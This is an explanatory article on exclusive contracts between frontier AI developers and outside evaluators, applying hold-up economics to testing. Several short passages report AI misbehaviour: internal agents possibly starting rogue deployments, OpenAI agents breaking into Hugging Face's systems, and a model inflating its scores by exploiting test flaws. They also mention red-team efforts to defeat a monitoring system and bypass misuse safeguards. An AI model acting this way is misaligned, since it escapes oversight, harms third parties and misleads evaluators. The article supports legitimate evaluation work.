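# Exclusive evaluator contracts and the independence of external AI testing

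## What evaluator contracts cover and what exclusivity means

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, let outside organisations test their models. Since 2026, some developers have also let outsiders inspect their internal safety practices. An evaluator contract sets out what the outside organisation (the evaluator) may examine and for how long, who pays, and what the evaluator may publish. The contract is exclusive if it also limits whom one side may deal with. For example, an evaluator might promise not to work for the developer's rivals, or a developer might promise to hire no other evaluator.

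Restrictions of this kind could help or harm outside testing. A developer may open more of its systems to an evaluator that does not also work with its competitors, and an evaluator that can count on one client may spend more on tests for it. But an evaluator with a single client has a lot to lose by displeasing that client. Whether the restriction helps or harms overall depends on its type and on the other terms of the contract.

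### How an engagement runs

The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Others are commercial firms, such as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, or government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, estimated that there are only a few dozen evaluator organisations worldwide.

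*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the different purposes for which developers bring in evaluators. An evaluator may check the developer's tests by re-running them or reviewing their method. It may also apply methods it chooses itself, or fill a gap in the developer's staff or expertise, for example by designing a bespoke test, one that fits a single developer's models, tools or internal systems.

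METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one engagement stage by stage. METR first set the scope, which was whether the AI agents that developers use in-house could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. METR let each company leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its own non-public information.

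Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

When METR prepares to test a non-public model, its staff usually give the model an animal codename, make a private copy of the testing code for that evaluation, and let only the people working on it see the model's outputs, according to its post on protecting confidential information (METR, 2026). METR shares its methods and tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of this work. So it can reuse most of the material with other clients, and only the adaptations are specific to one engagement. Less of the work is reusable when the evaluator tests a company's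 own internal systems. For example, one source for the risk report was an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Attacks on that system may teach METR something general, but they apply primarily to Anthropic.

METR tested the shared models and public ones, and combined the results with what the companies had told it. It wrote a private report for each participant, and each participant decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version and which to redact or anonymise. METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits in response. In the public report, published in May 2026,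 METR concluded that internal agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

Most engagements give the evaluator less, starting with time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 as often necessary. According to a late 2025 comparison of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, the longest unbroken stretch that any outside evaluator got before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that short deadlines and limited access and information make outside tests less rigorous.

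Developers have also tended to keep more control over the publication of results. METR noted that it had to submit certain reports for approval under earlier arrangements, but not under the pilot agreements. The clearest public evidence of the older practice is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduces excerpts from contracts for testing before release. The terms require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish or disclose their work. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

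### From remote testing to embedded evaluation

In remote testing, the evaluator sends questions or tasks to a model through an interface and studies its responses, but sees little of the company. Embedded evaluation gives outside staff access to a developer's systems, documents and people similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that some risks depend on how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, which testing the model from outside cannot assess.

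The shift took about three years. In early 2023 METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their public release. METR later stressed that these were informal pilots, not audits: a non-disclosure agreement covered everything, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and in OpenAI's case it could neither fine-tune the model nor test the final version. Remote tests of successive models followed in 2024 and 2025. For a review published in October 2025, METR (2025) received unredacted drafts of an internal risk report from Anthropic and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe the March 2026 exercise on Anthropic's monitoring as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked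 inside OpenAI to investigate how its agents had come to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported Anthropic's announcement in mid-October that six METR employees had such access, with company hardware and office space.

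The shift from remote to embedded testing matters for exclusivity. A remote tester learns how a model answers, but an embedded one may also learn how the developer trains models and where its defences are weak, which gives the developer more reason to care where that person works next.

### Who pays

Developers often pay their evaluators. OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute. The largest sums so far are in the arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. According to The Straits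 Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but regards this as a stopgap and thinks that pooled or government money should take over in the long run.

Donors pay for other work, such as METR's risk assessments. METR takes no compensation for these, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both tested GPT-5. The Chinese developer Z.ai worked with an academy under the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

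Some developers pay the evaluator no fee but let it use their models for free. METR, which is also funded by donors, gets access and free tokens (the units by which developers meter and bill model use) from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This saves significant money for an organisation that runs large tests. In a statement that NPR quoted, METR disclosed that free computing and access to non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

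An evaluator doesn't need a contract to test an openly available model. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba "with no company involvement". But such tests don't let the evaluator examine unreleased models or the company developing them.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Payment raises the question of independence, a word auditors have long used in two senses. An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties to the developer do not distort its findings. It is independent in appearance if outsiders have good reason to believe the findings are not distorted. Outsiders can assess appearance from contracts, funding and personal connections, but they can rarely observe independence in fact because they do not know what the evaluator would have written without those ties.

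Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in large companies, NPR reported, and the announcements of the evaluation deal did not mention it. The relationship gives readers a reason to wonder whether Faculty's staff will soften their findings, though it is not evidence that they will. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic itself says evaluators of frontier models should be financially and operationally independent of the developer, a condition that is hard to reconcile with direct funding.

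METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have pointed to its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Such links are hard to avoid in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

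There is also a little direct evidence on independence in fact. METR wrote that the need for good working relationships had affected some judgement calls in its 2026 pilot, including which redactions it contested, but it stood by its conclusions. METR served four developers and took no fee from any of them. An evaluator that relied on one developer for its whole income would have more at stake in the same decisions.

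### Five forms of exclusivity

"Exclusive" can describe several different arrangements, and an evaluator could accept one while refusing the rest. Exclusivity is also different from dependence, since an evaluator that happens to have only one client depends on it but is still free to look for another.

The broadest restriction on an evaluator is a clause that bars the whole organisation from serving rival developers. A testing firm with such a contract would have to turn down work from every competitor until the contract ended, even if it could use different staff and keep the projects separate.

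An exclusivity clause can also bind the developer, barring it from using any other evaluator. Suppose a developer promises one consultancy all of its outside testing of cyberattack capabilities for two years. The consultancy gets a secure income and may still work for others, but the developer can't get a second outside opinion on those capabilities during that time.

A dedicated team is a milder arrangement, in which the evaluator reserves certain staff for one developer and the rest of the organisation is free to work with others. The six METR employees at Anthropic are the nearest example. METR has continued to work with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. A week after the October announcement, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. NDTV's report describes the access that the six have but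 mentions no limit on their other work, so they may not be reserved for Anthropic.

Exclusivity can apply to a test without restricting who the evaluator or its staff can work for. If an evaluator builds a set of tasks around one developer's internal tools, the contract may reserve those tasks for that developer, and the evaluator would have to build new ones for the next client. OpenAI's published excerpts come close to this by limiting how the evaluator can reuse its "work product". The evaluator may use it for research, teaching and academic publication, provided that the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. It is unclear from the excerpts whether "work product" includes the tests as well as the results.

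Finally, a contract may require an individual who has worked inside one developer to wait for a period, often called a cooling-off period, before working for a rival. Unlike the other restrictions, this one takes effect when the work ends. An engineer who spent six months examining one company's safeguards might have to wait another six months before doing the same at a competitor.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | For how long | Evidence in AI evaluation |
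|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator may not serve rivals | The evaluator as an organisation | Normally the life of the contract | No known published example |
| Developer may use no other evaluator | The developer | Normally the life of the contract | No known published example |
| Dedicated team | The reserved staff, and the evaluator in how it assigns them | The length of the assignment | Partial: METR staff placed at Anthropic, with no known bar on other work |
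| Exclusive use of a test | Usually the evaluator, as the party that would reuse the test | As long as the licence or duty of confidence lasts, possibly beyond the contract | Partial: OpenAI limits commercial reuse of "work product" |
| Waiting period | Individual staff | A fixed time after the work ends | Proposed by Charnock and colleagues; no known published example |

### How much of this is public

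Very little of any evaluation contract is public. OpenAI's excerpts show the most wording, and they reveal part of the reason. They define the agreement's terms and conditions as confidential information, so an evaluator that signs such a contract cannot publish it. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes another contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The report also describes the only exclusivity term that developers and evaluators are known to have discussed, a bar on working inside two developers at the same time. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes reviews, test results and policy papers, but no contract.

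As of November 2026, no published contract between an AI developer and an evaluator is known to contain a full exclusivity clause in either direction. The contracts are mostly secret, so the parties' conduct is better evidence than the lack of a published example. METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026, so it is unlikely that either enforced a ban on working for rivals. OpenAI had nine outside organisations test GPT-5, so none of them can have had exclusive rights to its outside testing. Anthropic has said that its deal with Accenture is non-exclusive and that it will use other evaluators while Accenture works for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

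These cases cover the most prominent evaluators. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute about external testing but did not name the testing organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether those organisations also work for competitors.

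## Why bespoke tests expose both sides to hold-up

The main economic argument for tying an evaluator to one developer starts with the cost of bespoke tests. Once an evaluator has paid for a test that only one developer can use, that developer can press for better terms. The evaluator can do the same if the developer has planned a release around its report and has no time to find another evaluator. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's sunk investment, money or work that the other cannot recover, to get better terms. An evaluator that expects hold-up may never build the test.

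### Which parts of a test fit only one developer

A test of an AI agent usually has a set of tasks, a grading method, a baseline for comparison and a harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, tracks its work and retries failed steps. Much of this can be reused across developers. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR applies the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses to all the models it compares. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes similar reuse. The institute writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source framework, and compares models with human experts or novices. Human results on a task remain useful for comparison with later models, whichever developer trains them.

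The harness is harder to reuse. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on how to get the best performance from a model. It found that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyberattack exercises when the harness preserved the relevant information as the record of the work grew, so an evaluator that leaves out this feature would underestimate the model. Codex's command-line version is open source and can run other developers' models, but the work an evaluator does to fit it to one OpenAI model is mostly specific to OpenAI.

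Attacks on safeguards are even more specific to one developer. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse in cyberattacks, its experts found a way around them and built a custom harness to use it across many requests. The general approach may work on another company's safeguards, but those will have different weaknesses.

Embedded evaluation requires the most investment specific to one relationship. Before outside staff can examine how a developer monitors its agents, they have to learn how its logs and permissions work and which employees can answer their questions. The developer may have to vet them, clear them for sensitive systems and supply company hardware. Little of this helps them evaluate a rival developer. The developer's engineers also spend time explaining things to the evaluator, and the developer cannot recover that time if the evaluator leaves.

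All this is relationship-specific investment, spending that is worth more inside one relationship than anywhere else. Contract terms can make an investment more or less specific. For example, a set of tasks that would work on any model becomes specific to one developer if the contract forbids the evaluator from using it for other clients.

### What evaluators spend before and during testing

Evaluators often do much of the work before they have access to the model. The AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the report of results, before it starts setting up the model. It does this because the release may follow access so closely that staff would have no time for quality checks. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait. The drawback is that the institute has done most of the design work before it learns how much time and access it will get.

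Running the tests takes days or weeks, on top of the time needed to design them. The institute's lightest tier is a set of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard test takes one to two weeks and adds manual work, such as new attacks and attempts to draw out more of a particular model's abilities. The most thorough tier can take several weeks because it includes full testing by outside specialists and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

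Some work must be repeated for every model, even if the tasks stay the same. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tests.

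Computing adds to the cost of testing. In one cyberattack exercise, the AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A developer that supplies the tokens for free bears this cost, but it also decides how thorough the test can be.

Figures for the cost of a single test are harder to find than figures for how long one takes. Accenture's deal with Anthropic pays for general capacity, so its size is a poor guide to the price of one test.

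### How hold-up arises

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) used a printing press to illustrate hold-up. Its owner installs the press for a publisher, B, at an agreed $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 towards the cost of the press and $1,500 to run it. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, B can push the rent down to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by staying than by switching to C.

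The $2,000 difference is the owner's quasi-rent, the income from an existing client above what the owner could earn by replacing that client. Without C, the owner could only move the press to another site, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs. B could then take up to $3,000 a day.

The agreed price only partly protects the owner. B can claim that its newspaper is doing badly and that it will have to close unless the rent falls. The owner can sue, but that is slow and expensive, and the press earns less in the meantime.

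Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, trace hold-up to the limits of what two sides can write into a contract. In their model, two firms sign a contract, invest, and then decide how to use their assets once they know more about their circumstances. The contract cannot settle these decisions in advance because there are too many possible circumstances to describe. One of the paper's examples is a power station beside a coal mine, with a boiler that works badly if the coal is impure. When they sign, the owners cannot list every impurity that might matter, although it may later be obvious that the problem is ash.

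A developer and an evaluator can agree in January that the evaluator will test the developer's next model for cyberattack capabilities. They cannot yet know whether the model will have a new kind of memory, whether the developer will replace its monitoring system in April, or how many days a proper test will then need. Someone has to decide these things later, and the developer controls the model.

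The two sides therefore bargain again after the evaluator has built the test. Grossman and Hart assume that this bargaining costs nothing and that the parties split the gains from agreement equally. Each gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it earns if bargaining fails, plus half of whatever agreement adds. For the evaluator:

payment = *d*<sub>E</sub> + ½(*V* − *d*<sub>E</sub> − *d*<sub>D</sub>)

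*V* is the value of the test if the evaluator and the developer agree to use it, and *d*<sub>E</sub> and *d*<sub>D</sub> are their respective disagreement payoffs. The formula omits the cost of building the test because the evaluator has already spent that money, so it doesn't affect what the two can gain from agreeing.

The evaluator knows all this before it starts building, so it compares the full cost with its share of the value and invests too little or not at all. In Grossman and Hart's model, waste comes only from this early decision, because the later bargaining always leads to the best use of whatever the parties have built. Grossman and Hart also show that if the original contract could fix the later decisions, both sides would invest efficiently even if the contract did not mention investment.

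Their managers invest mainly in the productivity of their own firms, whereas an evaluator's test mainly benefits the developer. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give a closer example. They treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, here a yacht. The yacht's chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the passenger to cooperate, and an equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which does not cover the cost. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef does not need this particular skipper, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

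Like the chef, the evaluator pays for something that is valuable only when combined with an asset it does not control. Its share of that value shrinks with each additional party it needs, such as a laboratory that holds confidential data required for the test.

### A test that nobody builds

Suppose a test would cost an evaluator $2.0 million to build and be worth $3.0 million to the developer, perhaps by exposing a weakness before customers find it. Building the test would produce a net gain of $1.0 million. No other client could use the test, and neither side gets anything from it if they fail to agree.

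If the evaluator built the test, the two sides would then bargain over the $3.0 million and each would take $1.5 million. The evaluator foresees that this would leave it with a loss of $0.5 million, so it does not build the test.

| | Evaluator | Developer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator builds, and the parties keep to a price of $2.5m | +$0.5m | +$0.5m | +$1.0m |
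| Evaluator builds, and the parties split the $3.0m afterwards | −$0.5m | +$1.5m | +$1.0m |

The developer would do best if the evaluator built the test first and bargained over the price afterward. But the evaluator will not build it on those terms, which leaves the developer with nothing. The developer too would therefore be better off with a price of $2.5 million that it could not renegotiate. Paying in advance is one way to make that price credible, and promising to use no other evaluator may be another safeguard.

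With an equal split, the evaluator builds the test only if it is worth more than twice its cost, or $4.0 million here. Tests worth between $2.0 million and $4.0 million don't get built, even though they are worth more than they cost. The equal split also limits how thorough a test is. An evaluator that gets half of any extra value will stop improving the test once another dollar of work adds less than two dollars of value.

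Reusable parts reduce the problem. If $0.8 million of the $2.0 million went to tasks and grading code whose cost the evaluator could recover from other clients, it would have only $1.2 million at risk. Its $1.5 million share would cover that, so it would build the test.

The equal split is an assumption, though Grossman and Hart expect their results to hold for many other divisions. In this example, the evaluator would need two thirds of the value to break even.

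A developer could also hold up an evaluator that doesn't work for money. METR charges nothing, so the developer has no fee to cut, but METR learns little about an unreleased model if the developer withholds access. The developer could use this dependence to bargain over what METR examines or publishes.

### Pressure from the developer and from the evaluator

Once a test is ready, a developer can use its position to delay access, offer fewer days or tokens than the evaluator planned for, or drop an internal system from the scope. It can also withhold a version of the model without the usual safeguards, which the AI Security Institute considers essential for finding out what a model can do. The evaluator then has to choose between running a weaker test and not testing at all.

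Such moves are hard to tell apart from ordinary delays. Release schedules slip and security reviews run late, so an evaluator can rarely prove that the developer used a delay to get better terms. SecureBio lost a day with Astra, a fifth of its agreed testing time, but that alone is not evidence of hold-up.

An evaluator is best placed to demand more money just before a release. Suppose a developer has promised its customers or a regulator an outside report, and its evaluator has agreed to a fee of $2.5 million, to be paid on completion. Each week of delay would cost the developer $1 million, and a replacement would charge the same fee but need three weeks to learn the systems. The evaluator could demand almost $3 million more, and the developer would still lose less by paying than by replacing it. The evaluator could do this without openly breaking the contract by saying that the model turned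 out to be harder to test than expected, much as Klein and colleagues imagine a press owner inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs.

A clear contract would not remove this threat, because the developer would miss its release date long before a court ruled. Klein and colleagues suggest that such urgency helps explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper cannot delay tomorrow's edition, but a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a press almost anywhere in the country.

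The evaluator's power depends on whether the developer needs the report. A developer that is free to release its model without one can refuse to pay more. Nonprofit evaluators that charge no fee cannot raise their price, but they could ask for wider access or more freedom to publish. Readers of the report might welcome either, but for the developer it would still be hold-up.

Both sides can protect themselves, but doing so has drawbacks. Klein and colleagues expect firms at risk of hold-up to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise need and to avoid investments that lock them in. A developer might keep a second evaluator familiar with its systems. An evaluator might invest in general tests it can use with any client, even if a bespoke test would reveal more about the developer's risks.

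### Rapid progress shortens the payback period

A test of AI capabilities loses its value once models find it too easy, whereas a printing press can stay useful for decades. METR expanded its task suite in January 2026 and re-tested models on the new version. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

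METR can use its suite on many developers' models before the suite stops being useful, while a bespoke test has to earn back its cost from a single developer's releases. Suppose the $3.0 million in the example comes from four successive models, at $0.75 million each. If the test is too easy for the fourth model, its value falls to $2.25 million. The test is still worth building, but the evaluator's half falls to $1.125 million and the evaluator's loss grows to $0.875 million. If the test lasts for only two models, its value of $1.5 million does not cover the cost, so it would not be worth building even if both sides could be trusted completely.

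A test of a monitoring system may also become useless when the developer replaces the system. Tasks lose their value if they or their answers end up in a model's training data, since a high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks, and the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. But these precautions can make it harder for the evaluator to show potential clients what it has built.

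### What coal contracts show

The best-known evidence on how firms respond to the risk of hold-up comes from the coal industry. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. He found that where relationship-specific investments mattered more, the parties made longer commitments at signing and relied less on repeated bargaining. This fits the theory, since a long contract gives each side fewer chances to reopen the terms after the other has invested.

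Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, found a similar pattern in one coal region. Contracts lasted longer where mines had invested in reserves and where utilities had built generating units for a particular coal.

These are correlations, and firms choose their investments and contracts together. A utility may build a specialised plant because it already expects a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to avoid this problem by studying a change the firms had not chosen, the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act. He compared how contracts changed for the utilities the amendment affected and for others. Where the amendment made investments less specific, utilities moved to shorter, fixed-price contracts. This makes it more likely that specific investment is a cause of long contracts.

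It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. According to Kosnik and Lange (2009), the average coal contract lasted around 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s. A contract that long between a developer and an evaluator would outlast many generations of models, and the parties could hardly guess what the evaluator would be testing by the end. A utility also wants good coal and can measure its ash content, whereas a developer may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one, and outsiders will struggle to tell which they are reading.

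Joskow's results also concern the length of contracts, not the amount of investment. They suggest that firms take the risk of hold-up seriously, but they don't show how many worthwhile mines or power stations were never built because of it. Those unbuilt projects would be the equivalent of the missing $2.0 million test.

### When reputation is enough

Grossman and Hart's model treats the relationship as a single event, but developers and evaluators often meet again, and a party that exploits the other may lose its future business. Klein and colleagues consider this a major restraint on hold-up. They cite research by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who found that businesses rely mostly on informal understandings and very rarely on legal sanctions.

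The restraint works if the present value of future gains from the relationship exceeds the one-time gain from exploiting it. In the example, a developer that has agreed to pay $2.5 million gains $1.0 million by forcing the price down to $1.5 million. If it keeps its word, it gains $0.5 million from that test and the same from each later one. It therefore needs to expect at least three further tests for keeping its word to be more profitable, because two would only match the $1.0 million even without discounting.

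Some relationships in AI evaluation last for years. METR's list of evaluations includes nine reports from March 2023 to June 2026 on OpenAI models tested in partnership with the company, and five up to September 2026 on Anthropic models tested in the same way. A developer that mistreated METR would put later tests at risk. Other evaluators might also hear about it, since there are only a few dozen in the world. The coal market offers some support for this, as Kerkvliet and Shogren found that contracts became shorter as trading partners gained experience of each other. One explanation is that trust had replaced some of the protection of a long contract.

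But reputation depends on other people finding out. If contracts are confidential and a late start could have an innocent cause, other evaluators may never learn that a developer went back on its terms.

The prospect of repeat business also fails to prevent hold-up when both sides know the relationship is about to end. The developer has no future business to lose on the final test, so the evaluator will not build it. The test before it then becomes the last one in practice, and the same reasoning applies to that test and every earlier one. Klein and colleagues suggest two remedies. A third party, such as an escrow agent, can hold money that a firm forfeits if it breaks the terms. A firm may also want to protect its wider reputation with future partners, even if it will never deal with this one again.

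An evaluator could also gain more from one threat than from several years of honest work, because a week's delay to a major model may cost a developer more than the evaluator earns in a year. Klein and colleagues propose that the party that might cheat be paid more than its costs for as long as it behaves well, so that it has a valuable income to lose. That income would give an evaluator a reason to keep to the agreed price, but also a reason to avoid findings that might lead the developer to end the contract.

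## When exclusivity encourages investment and when it discourages it

An exclusivity clause looks like a natural remedy when a developer can hold up an evaluator by threatening to hire someone else, because the clause forbids that. *Why Use Requirement Contracts?* (Rasmusen 2016) explains why such a clause may work where a promise about quality fails. A buyer can falsely complain of poor quality to force down the price, and a court may be unable to tell whether the supplier delivered the right product, but it can tell which supplier delivered it. Similarly, an arbitrator would struggle to judge whether a test of an AI model was thorough, but could easily find out that the developer had hired a second evaluator.

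In the model in Segal and Whinston's *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments* (2000), exclusivity has no effect on investments that are valuable only inside the relationship, even though these are the most exposed to hold-up. It can increase or reduce investments that also change what the parties could get elsewhere.

### How the model works

Segal and Whinston study a contract that stops a buyer from purchasing from more than one seller. When a contract bars an evaluator from serving a developer's rivals, the evaluator corresponds to the buyer, because it gives up its alternatives, and the developer corresponds to the seller. Here the developer pays the evaluator, whereas in their model the buyer pays the seller, but this difference does not affect the result.

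*Procompetitive Justifications for Exclusive Contracts*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, presents a simplified version of the model. The two sides first sign a contract, which may include an exclusivity clause. They then make investments that the contract cannot specify, and finally bargain and split the gains equally, as in Grossman and Hart's model.

Let *V* be the value of the evaluator's work to the developer and *W* its value to a rival. *V* is larger than *W*, so the evaluator always ends up working for the developer. Rivals compete for the evaluator's services, so it could collect the whole of *W* if its talks with the developer failed. *W* is therefore the evaluator's disagreement payoff, while the developer's is zero. (An alternative that the evaluator can take only by leaving for good follows a different rule.)

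Without exclusivity, an agreement adds *V* − *W* to what the parties would have had anyway, and each takes half of that:

evaluator: *W* + ½(*V* − *W*) = (*V* + *W*)/2

developer: ½(*V* − *W*) = (*V* − *W*)/2

If the evaluator may not serve rivals, its disagreement payoff falls to zero and each side gets *V*/2. The clause moves *W*/2 from the evaluator to the developer. For example, if *V* is $6 million and *W* is $4 million, the evaluator gets $5 million and the developer $1 million without exclusivity, but each gets $3 million with it. The evaluator works for the same developer in both cases, and the rival affects the outcome only because the evaluator can threaten to work for it instead.

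### Why exclusivity may leave investment unchanged

Suppose an investment raises *V* by Δ*V* and *W* by Δ*W*. Whoever makes the investment pays its full cost and receives the following gain in the later bargaining:

| Who invests | Gain without exclusivity | Gain if the evaluator may not serve rivals | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | (Δ*V* + Δ*W*)/2 | Δ*V*/2 | Lower by Δ*W*/2 |
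| Developer | (Δ*V* − Δ*W*)/2 | Δ*V*/2 | Higher by Δ*W*/2 |

If the investment affects *V* alone, Δ*W* is zero and the clause doesn't change what either side gains from investing. The clause still moves *W*/2 to the developer, but the amount is the same whether or not anybody invests, so neither side has a reason to change its plans.

The test in the earlier example costs $2.0 million and is worth $3.0 million to one developer and nothing to anyone else. If *V* was $6 million before, the test raises it to $9 million, while *W* stays at $4 million. The evaluator's income would rise from $5.0 million to $6.5 million without exclusivity and from $3.0 million to $4.5 million with it. Both increases are $1.5 million, less than the test costs, so the evaluator does not build it under either contract.

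The same holds for the size of an investment. If the evaluator spends *i* on a test, the best amount for the two sides together is the one at which the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to *V*, or *V*′(*i*) = 1. The evaluator stops earlier:

without exclusivity: ½[*V*′(*i*) + *W*′(*i*)] = 1

with exclusivity: ½*V*′(*i*) = 1

If the spending does not affect *W*, both conditions become *V*′(*i*) = 2, as in the basic hold-up example, so the exclusivity clause does not change how much the evaluator invests.

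The result depends on the two sides being able to renegotiate the clause. A numerical example in *Please Hold Me UP* (de Meza and Selvaggi, 2003) shows why. A supplier can spend $95 million designing a car body worth $200 million to a carmaker. The carmaker could instead pay $80 million for an existing body worth $100 million, a gain of $20 million. Without exclusivity, the supplier would get half of the remaining $180 million, or $90 million, which is less than its cost, so it would not invest. If the carmaker may buy only from this supplier, the supplier gets half of the full $200 million, or $100 million, which covers its cost.

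But a supplier with exclusive rights can earn money even if it designs nothing, because the carmaker would pay it for permission to buy the existing body. An equal split of the $20 million gain would give the supplier $10 million. Designing the new body would then raise its income by $90 million, from $10 million to $100 million, which is not enough for it to invest. Exclusivity solves the problem in this example only if the supplier cannot sell such permission.

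### Tests that would also be useful to rivals

Most tests are useful to at least one other developer. Suppose the $2.0 million test adds $3.0 million to *V* and $1.2 million to *W*, because a rival's AI agents have some of the same weaknesses. Without exclusivity, the evaluator gains half of $4.2 million, or $2.1 million, and builds the test. If it may not serve rivals, it gains only half of $3.0 million, or $1.5 million, and does not build it. The clause prevents an investment that would make the two sides $1.0 million better off.

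The effect reverses if specialising in one developer makes the evaluator less useful to others. Suppose an evaluator could rebuild its tools around one developer's logs for $1.3 million, which would add $3.0 million to *V* but take $1.0 million off *W*. Without exclusivity, the evaluator would gain only $1.0 million before costs, because specialising weakens its bargaining position, so it would not make the change. With exclusivity, specialising would not weaken its bargaining position, so it would gain $1.5 million before costs and make the change.

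An evaluator may also invest mainly to improve its bargaining position. Suppose a test costs $1.2 million and adds $1.0 million to *V* and $2.0 million to *W*, with *V* still the larger of the two. Without exclusivity, the evaluator gains $1.5 million before costs and builds the test, even though the developer that will use it values it at less than it cost. With exclusivity, the evaluator would gain only $0.5 million before costs, so it doesn't build the test. Discouraging investment is a benefit here. Georgiadis notes that, in general, the effect on welfare depends on whether there would otherwise be too little or too much investment.

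### Training and tools that the developer provides

The argument for exclusivity is stronger when the developer invests in the evaluators, for example by preparing outside staff for an embedded evaluation. Some of that preparation may also make those staff better at evaluating a rival developer.

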